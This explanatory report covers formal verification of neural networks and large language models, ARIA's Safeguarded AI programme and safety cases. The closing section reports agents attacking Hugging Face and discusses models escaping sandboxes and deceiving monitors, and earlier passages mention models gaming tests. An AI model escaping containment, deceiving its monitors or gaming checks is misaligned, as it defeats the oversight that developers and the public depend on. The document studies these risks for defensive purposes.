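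Extra knowledge can remove the obstacle. An engineer who knows which transitions are possible can identify the safe lane without any samples. Delgrange and colleagues note that guarantees for temporal logic are available when the possible transitions are known. Knowing a lower limit on the probability of any possible accident also helps. If that limit is 0.001 per step, about 3,000 steps without an accident show with 95 per cent confidence that the lane is safe.

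A time limit makes very rare accidents unimportant. Over 1,000 steps, the dangerous lane causes an accident with a probability of only 0.00001, so either choice is nearly optimal. Discounting has a similar effect because it gives less weight to distant events, which lets Delgrange and colleagues bound values from finite samples. However, the bound then applies to the discounted value rather than the probability of success. In Doom with eight opponents, the agent reached its goal in 89 per cent of runs, but the measured discounted value was 0.234.

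## Why proofs about the network do not reach large language models

A large language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. Its weights are fixed after training, so a network verifier could in principle analyse it like an image classifier. In practice, the calculations become too large or their bounds become too loose. Many of the properties people care about also have no specification to prove.

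### Parameters, neurons and tokens

Manino and colleagues tested software verifiers on network code with up to 170,000 parameters. They note that network verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons, but say that going beyond a few million remains difficult. Some open-weight language models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have about a trillion parameters.

Only the first and last of these figures use the same unit, and they differ by a factor of about six million. A network with a million neurons can have far more or far fewer than a million parameters, because a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds 1,000 parameters in a fully connected layer, while thousands of neurons in a convolutional layer can share the same few weights.

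Verifying a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, also takes more work as the text gets longer. Every token passes through every layer, so a verifier has to bound each neuron 1,000 times for a text of 1,000 tokens. Each attention head, the part that relates tokens to one another, compares every token with itself and all earlier ones, which gives about 500,000 comparisons.

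### Undecided neurons and depth

If bound propagation leaves 60 ReLUs undecided, branch and bound may have to check up to 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁸. At a billion cases per second, checking them all would take 36 years, and ten more undecided ReLUs would raise this to 37,000 years.

A text can easily leave 60 neurons undecided. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, analysed small sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and at least 512 ReLUs per layer for each word. The largest of them uses more than 60,000 ReLUs for a 20-word sentence, so about 60 stay undecided if only one in a thousand does. Splitting also achieves less in many language models. GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) uses a smooth curve instead of the ReLU, and no finite number of splits turns a curve into straight pieces.

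Most methods for transformers therefore rely on relaxations, which lose precision with depth. Linear bounds are inexact for every curved function and every product of two uncertain numbers, and each layer starts from the widened ranges of the one before. Liu and colleagues compared their tighter relaxation with a 2020 one by Shi and colleagues. The two proved robustness for changes of similar size with one layer, but with six layers the newer method could handle changes up to 3.6 times as large.

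### How bounds pass through attention

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention head computes three further lists from it, called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the head compares its query with the keys of the tokens it can see:

sⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of the query. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. In an ordinary layer, a verifier multiplies uncertain signals by fixed weights, but in attention it has to multiply uncertain queries by uncertain keys, and then uncertain attention weights by uncertain values.

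Suppose one number q from a query lies between q_L and q_U, and the matching number k from a key lies between k_L and k_U. Because (q − q_L)(k − k_L) and (q_U − q)(k_U − k) can't be negative, two linear lower bounds hold:

qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L

qk ≥ k_U·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_U

Now let a token attend to itself, with q = k = x and x between −1 and 1. The product is x², which is never negative. The first bound becomes −2x − 1 and the second becomes 2x − 1, and each falls to −3 at one end of the range. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, and weighting them equally gives −1 everywhere. The older method always uses the first bound. Liu and colleagues use gradient methods to search for the best weighted average, much as alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the slopes of its ReLU bounds. Even the best weighted average is 1 below the true minimum of 0.

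At the midpoint of both ranges, each bound is too low by the product of the ranges' half-widths. If both ranges double in width, this error quadruples. An attention score in GPT-2 small adds up 64 such products, and the uncertainty from one layer enters both factors of each product in the next.

Bounding the attention weights and the values separately also makes the output bounds looser. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first has score x and value 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, and the second has score 0 and value 0. The first token's weight is then between 0.5 and 0.731, and its value is at most 1, so separate bounds give an upper bound of 0.731 on the output. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0, because a higher score always comes with a lower value.

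Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the main difficulty lies in the product of query and key rather than in the softmax. If the query is fixed, a computer can efficiently find the exact worst case for an attention head, which took a median of 0.13 seconds for GPT-2 small. If the query and a key can both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the score can vary by about one or two units, no fast algorithm can always estimate the worst case to within half a per cent of the output's range, unless P = NP.

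Ataei also developed a certificate that bounds all the products in a head together. The table compares it with linear bound propagation on GPT-2 small. It shows the median amount by which each bound exceeds the worst case found, as a share of the range over which the head's output can move. Every token vector may change by up to the stated fraction of its length.

| Permitted change | CROWN | CROWN with optimised slopes | Ataei's certificate |
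|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

These results are for single heads that see five tokens. CROWN takes about 0.02 seconds per head, and the new certificate takes about 22 seconds. The certificate takes 115 seconds with nine tokens and 382 seconds with 13.

Whole blocks are harder because separate errors add up. If a list of d numbers lies within distance ρ of zero, their squares sum to at most ρ². A tool that bounds each square separately allows ρ² for each, or dρ² in total, although no single input can make every square that large. In one step of GPT-2 small, which rescales a list of 768 numbers, the corresponding overestimate is a factor of 767. For the curved part of a whole block's effect on a later head, Ataei's formula predicts a median factor of 140. CROWN's measured looseness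 closely followed the predictions for the smaller perturbations.

### Text that becomes the next input

A classifier gives one answer, while a language model chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the result. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) identifies this as the basic difficulty in certifying generated text, because changing one token affects the probabilities of all later ones.

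Suppose the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If a verifier proves that the same token scores highest for every permitted input, it can add that token to the text and continue with one case. If two tokens remain possible, the verifier has to follow both. After 20 such steps there are about a million texts, and after 60 there are about 10¹⁸. Many systems instead choose tokens at random according to their scores, so a specification would have to limit the probability of a bad text rather than rule it out.

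### The largest transformers in recent work

The largest transformers in verification work from 2025 and 2026 appear to be GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the attention inside these models. One property they studied is that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token even if every number in every embedding changes by up to ε.

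Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, the researchers certified one head on all 60 but the other on only one sentence. The more stable head still passed on 95 per cent at ε = 0.001, but it failed at 0.002. These first-layer certificates use bounds derived entirely by calculation.

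For deeper layers, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On GPT-2 medium, with changes of around 0.001, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for violations found none in 90.9 per cent of cases, so the true share of cases without violations can't be higher. Zhang and colleagues call all their certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. But samples can miss the largest error, so the results for deeper layers are weaker than a proof. The method can also fall back on an analytical bound, which is slower to satisfy.

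Liu and colleagues proved robustness for whole classifiers, though much smaller ones. Judging by their widths, the six-layer models have roughly nine million weights, not counting the embeddings, and they use a simplified form of normalisation. The proofs show that the predicted sentiment of a sentence stays the same when the embedding of one word changes by a limited amount. Finding the largest change for which the proof succeeds took 973.5 seconds on average for film reviews, compared with 11.4 seconds for the older, less precise method.

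### Compact proofs from mechanistic interpretability

A proof might be shorter if it used knowledge of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the calculations inside a network that produce its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) used such explanations to prove lower bounds on how accurately one-layer, attention-only transformers output the largest of K numbers.

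Running the model on every input gives its exact accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, and each additional number multiplies this by 64. Suppose researchers know that the model attends to the largest number and copies it. A simplified proof can compare the attention for each pair of numbers, which takes 64² = 4,096 comparisons, and separately check how well the attention head copies each number. To cover all inputs, the proof has to combine the worst results of both checks. This can give a bound below the true accuracy, because the weakest attention and the worst copying may never occur on the same input.

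Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. They also used the tightness of the bound to judge how faithful an explanation is, since a proof built on a wrong description loses precision. The main obstacle was what they call "structureless errors", small deviations that the explanation doesn't account for. If 100 such errors can each shift a result by 0.01 and their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic estimates of typical behaviour might avoid this problem, though such estimates would no longer guarantee the bound.

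*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) takes up the related idea of proving claims about a small circuit within a model, in this case one that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani removed the normalisation steps, used activation functions that a solver can handle more easily, and replaced a learned attention pattern with a short symbolic program.

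The resulting circuit has three connections. In 66.61 seconds, a solver proved that it makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that it still does so if each number in the model's final internal state changes by up to 0.01. The second proof is easy because only a linear calculation remains after that state. If m is the lead of the correct mark and u and u′ are the output weights of the two marks, the condition is

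m > 0.01 · Σ|uᵢ − u′ᵢ|

The proof covers the modified circuit, not the original model or prompts outside the list. It also compares only the two marks, so some other token could score higher than both. Choosing the right closing bracket is nearly the same task, but a circuit extracted for it was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

### Randomised smoothing and other probabilistic certificates

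Randomised smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer, without analysing the weights. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, an attacker who can change only a few words can't overturn it.

The guarantee is easy to calculate for a version that hides words. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each copy shows the model five of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes one word, 75 per cent of the possible copies stay the same because they don't show it. The attack can lower an answer's share of the vote by at most 25 percentage points, so an answer with more than 75 per cent keeps its majority. If the attacker changes two words, about 45 per cent of the copies can change, and the answer needs about 95 per cent of the vote to be sure of keeping its majority.

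The true share is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples. If 870 of 1,000 copies give the same answer, then with 95 per cent confidence that answer's true share is at least about 85 per cent. This is enough to guarantee the answer when one word is changed, but not when two are. The guarantee is statistical, but it covers every possible one-word change, not just random ones.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models under word substitution. It takes replacements from the dictionary database WordNet, from words with similar embeddings and from specialist word lists. The evaluation used 2,000 examples from each dataset and 1,000 altered versions of each example. The paper reports the average number of substitutions covered and the share of examples certified at each level.

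The method works with any model that can be run often enough, but its guarantee applies to the voting system rather than to a single run of the model. A user would have to pay for the extra runs or accept an answer without the guarantee. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as a class or a number, and free-text answers may differ on every run.

Conformal prediction needs fewer assumptions about the model, but its guarantee is probabilistic. If 999 inputs are drawn at random, the error on another input from the same source will exceed the largest error among them with probability at most 1/1,000, averaged over all such draws. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs an attacker chooses. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the probabilistic method in the verifier NNV is of this type.

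### Properties without a formal definition

The formula for robustness to a word change is much like the one for images. Liu and colleagues require the original class to keep the highest score as long as the embedding of each changed word moves by at most ε and all other embeddings stay the same. This condition is precise enough for a verifier, but it may not describe what a user wants. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region can contain few meaningful words. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so regions of this size contain no alternative word.

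A specification can list the permitted synonyms instead. Five choices for each of 20 words give about 95 trillion sentences. Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case for a single attention head without checking every sentence, but the method doesn't extend to a whole model. The list can also be wrong. A dictionary may give "cheap" and "inexpensive" as synonyms, but replacing one with the other in a hotel review can change its tone, so a classifier might be right to change its answer.

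For generated text, even robustness is hard to define. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* studies attackers who tamper with training data. An existing defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and chooses the output by vote. One altered training example affects only one model, so it can reduce the winning output's lead by at most two votes. A lead of 21 votes is therefore safe against ten altered examples. According to the paper, this defence counts every change of wording as harmful, so it proposes certifying instead that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, such as a wrong quantity. This still requires someone to specify which outputs are harmful.

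Honesty and harmlessness have no accepted formal definition. A specification of honesty would need a set of honest answers for every question, and that set depends on what is true and perhaps also on what the model represents as true. Harmlessness depends on who reads an answer and what they do with it, since the same information about a poison can help a doctor or a murderer.

Developers could write a formal specification by training a second network to recognise harmful text and requiring its score for the language model's output to stay below a limit. A proof that the model meets this specification would be valid, but the model could still produce harmful text that the second network fails to recognise. Simpler requirements, such as never producing an exact string from a list, are easy to define but cover only a small part of what people mean by harm.

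### Better algorithms and easier networks

Some researchers expect progress from better algorithms and from models designed for verification. Liu and colleagues expect their optimisation method to work on more complex transformers, because its computational requirements relative to the older method's stay roughly constant as layers are added. Ataei's certificate leaves a far smaller gap than CROWN on the same heads. Ataei also gives a formula for the factor that determines the certificate's precision, and developers could penalise that factor during training.

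Training can already help with smaller language tasks. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trains models to limit both how strongly the output reacts to a word substitution and how quickly that sensitivity changes. It reports certified accuracy up to 23.4 per cent better than earlier methods, with competitive accuracy on unaltered text. Somani's results suggest that some changes to the architecture also have little effect on performance. Replacing the softmax and the activation function and then removing normalisation raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 3.134 to 3.206.

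The same studies also give reasons for doubt. The older method that Liu and colleagues use as a baseline took 0.06 seconds with one layer and 11.4 seconds with six, about 190 times as long. A method whose running time stays in constant proportion to the baseline's therefore also slows down rapidly as layers are added. Ataei's certificate takes minutes to compute for one head with 13 tokens, while language models have many heads and process much longer texts. When tokens could change by 1 per cent, 94 per cent of the GPT-2 cases fell in a range where all the methods Ataei tested on artificial heads gave loose bounds.

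The hardness results concern worst cases, so training might produce models that are easier to verify, but nobody knows how much ability a large model would lose through such training. Somani's bracket circuit shows that even a simple behaviour can depend on every attention head in a model, in which case a verifier can ignore little of it. Even if verification were faster, someone would still have to define honesty before a verifier could check for it.

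## Guarantees for systems that contain a large unverified model

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model as a whole, but it can be easy to check a proof about something the model has written. If a model with a trillion parameters writes a ten-line program, the proof only has to cover those ten lines. Similarly, a shield can block an unsafe action without access to the weights of the policy that proposed it. In both cases the guarantee comes from checking the model's output, so the model itself can stay unverified.

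### A sorting function with a proof

Suppose a user asks a language model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that it works. The model replies with two short functions, in which x : rest means a list that starts with x:

```
insert(x, [])       = [x]
insert(x, y : rest) = x : y : rest          if x ≤ y
                    = y : insert(x, rest)   otherwise

sort([])       = []
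sort(x : rest) = insert(x, sort(rest))
```

To sort [3, 1, 2], the program first sorts [1, 2] and then inserts 3 at the right place.

The user's specification is that sort(L) is in ascending order for every list L. The model's proof uses induction on the length of the list. The empty list is in order. If sort(rest) is in order, inserting x keeps it in order, because x goes directly in front of the first number that is at least as large. A checker accepts each step of the full proof only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. If the model had written ≥ instead of ≤, insert(3, [1]) would return [3, 1]. The specification would then be false, so every attempted proof would contain a step that no rule allows, and the checker would reject the proof.

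Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker. People have to understand that code, but not the program or its proof. If the checker rejects a proof, the program may still be correct, since the model may have written a bad proof of a true statement. The user then has no verified program yet and can ask for another attempt.

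Now suppose the model sends this program instead:

```
sort(L) = []
```

The empty list is in ascending order, so the program meets the specification for every input, and the proof takes one step. The checker is right to accept it. The mistake is the user's, who forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Some obvious repairs are still incomplete:

| What the specification requires | Output for [3, 1, 3] that passes |
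|---|---|
| Ascending order | [] |
| Ascending order and the same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order and the same numbers, ignoring repeats | [1, 3] |
| Ascending order and every number equally often | Only [1, 3, 3] |

The last version allows exactly one output for each input, but it doesn't limit the running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one also passes, even though a list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

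### World model, specification and verifier

A proof about a robot or a medical adviser needs a description of the outside world, unlike the sorting proof, because the rules of the programming language determine what a sorting program returns. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has three additional components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof about the car in the cross-wind had the same structure, and its world model included the limits on wind and sensor errors.

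The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
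| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof that people can read and check |

The upper levels of the verifier scale differ in what a user knows after a finite time. At level 6, the user cannot tell how much of the search remains. At level 8, a formula gives the amount remaining, and at level 9, the verifier gives a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for strong guarantees, although their definition also allows estimates that become accurate only as computing time grows.

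A high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another. If the world model is level 1, meaning a trained black-box simulator, a level 9 proof relative to it applies only to the simulator. A system can still combine a detailed model of its sensors with a much rougher model of the people around it.

The paper suggests modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check each one. The model for a delivery robot might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, the pedestrian can come 1 metre closer in that time, so the robot has to keep that distance in addition to its own braking distance. The proof then doesn't depend on predicting where anyone will walk. It doesn't cover a child who runs at 4 metres per second, and raising the limit to cover the child would make the robot keep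 a larger distance from everyone.

The paper's examples vary widely in difficulty. In one, a large language model translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires that both programs behave alike and that the Rust program be free of certain security flaws, and the world model covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is a medical diagnosis agent, whose world model would have to describe human physiology and disease.

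### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this framework since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified check on its proposals.

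The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the competition for it in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably not have selected a winner. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required capabilities anyway. The money went to the programme's other main task, an open-source toolkit for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

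ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview, the original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had proved wrong. In the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

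By December 2026, ARIA had announced eight cybersecurity projects with a total of £22 million in funding. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for these projects required work in eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking the results of each sprint. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded teams also includes 22 theory projects. Alessandro Abate, who worked on value functions as certificates, leads one of them, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked on the car proof, co-leads another.

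ARIA's overview gives no measured results for a finished system. The application it describes in most detail is the supply of medicines. A team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and is now working with companies to test its tools. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, as evidence that verified software can resist attack. The programme produced verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. HACMS supports the case for formal verification, but it predates the AI-written proofs on which ARIA now relies.

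### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics argue that nobody can build an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a machine that makes DNA to order but provably can't produce certain pathogens. A proof is realistic if the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, because the machine's software only has to compare strings of letters. But if the specification forbids every sequence that could harm people, the proof needs a model of how an unknown virus would behave in a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likens meeting this demand to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even a perfect biological theory would need detailed measurements of the body in question, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic.

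Their main reply is that a guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, this is about 90 per cent. The calculation is sound, but somebody has to establish ε. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 0.00001 takes about 300,000 independent test steps without an error, under the conditions in which the system will operate. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say developers should assume that those conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will create new situations. The guarantee would then depend on the kind of extrapolation from tests that it was meant to replace.

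They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs a model good enough to find one plan that succeeds, while a safety proof requires a model that includes every route to harm.

A third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps because engineers can monitor explicit assumptions while the system runs. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, a monitor checks whether conditions still match the model and hands control to a simpler backup system if they don't. The backup can help only if the mismatch is detectable early enough, and proving that the backup works also requires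 a model, although a less demanding one.

Even if the model is accurate, a proof may not apply to the machine in front of the user. A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't see which program is answering, and a proof about a circuit doesn't rule out a manufacturing defect in a particular chip. Defenders answer that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start, rather than verify existing ones. Dalrymple and colleagues describe hardware built from simple verified modules, with sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. Ammann's thesis lists the link between a proof and the actual system among the problems that still need work.

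These objections are strongest against claims about biology and human behaviour, and they hardly affect the sorting function or the translation from C to Rust. ARIA's move from physical systems to software therefore also takes the programme towards problems whose proofs need less modelling, though the reason ARIA gives is the speed of AI progress.

### What machine-written proofs change

Checking a proof has always taken much less work than writing one. In her 2026 letter, Ammann says that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

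AI systems are now reducing this cost. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Failures are less serious with a checker, because nobody mistakes them for successes. If a model had a 27 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one verified program 96 per cent of the time. But real attempts are not independent, and a model may fail the hardest tasks every time.

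Ammann also describes a larger example from 2026. The developers of the proof language Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, into Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but alone it has a gap like the one in the first sorting specification, because a compressor and decompressor that both return every file unchanged would satisfy it. Further requirements would have to cover the file format and the degree of compression.

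In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple expects proof checkers to be harder for AI systems to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. A proof checker would reject a program that passes 100 tests by memorising their answers. If the specification is incomplete, however, more attempts don't help, because a search that stops at the first accepted program may stop at one that returns an empty list. Ammann's thesis accordingly says that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. The checkers also need more scrutiny, and her letter suggests verifying them.

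Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help to write specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates differ. For the sorting task, it could show the user that one candidate accepts [] as the sorted version of [3, 1] and the other does not. The user would immediately see what the first one omits. The choice is harder when a specification defines acceptable risk to the public, because the people affected may disagree and a proof cannot settle their disagreement.

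World models present a different difficulty, because their accuracy depends on observations. A language model can write a simulation of an epidemic, and a prover can derive consequences from it, but neither step shows that the disease spreads as the simulation assumes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally, and update those models as they gather experience. It cites research in which the error of a learned model can be measured. However, in the experiments by Delgrange and colleagues with composed policies, the measured errors were too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

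Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most where a good specification exists and the program's behaviour hardly depends on the physical world, as with compilers, cryptographic code and network filters. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verifying such software but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, and that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

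### Safety cases

AI developers propose to rely on safety cases, a broader kind of argument, for their own models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, which may be a proof, a statistical bound, a test result or an expert's judgement.

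OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

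OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. During research it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can access, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It also believes that frontier training should run without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. OpenAI says that an incident in July, in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, showed why sandboxes alone are not enough.

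How much protection several layers add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one dangerous run in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur in one run in 100,000. But a model capable enough to escape the sandbox may also be capable enough to deceive the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape and the combined rate is one in 1,000, the same as with the sandbox alone. A safety case that multiplies the two rates needs evidence of independence, which tests on less capable models may not provide.

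Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, but want them to contain quantifiable guarantees. Formal proofs can support individual claims in a safety case. For example, a proof that a sandbox's code never forwards a network request would hold for every model inside it, however capable, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. ARIA's projects on containing AI agents could produce such proofs. Claims that a monitor detects deception or that a model is aligned would still depend on tests and judgement, because neither property has an accepted formal specification.
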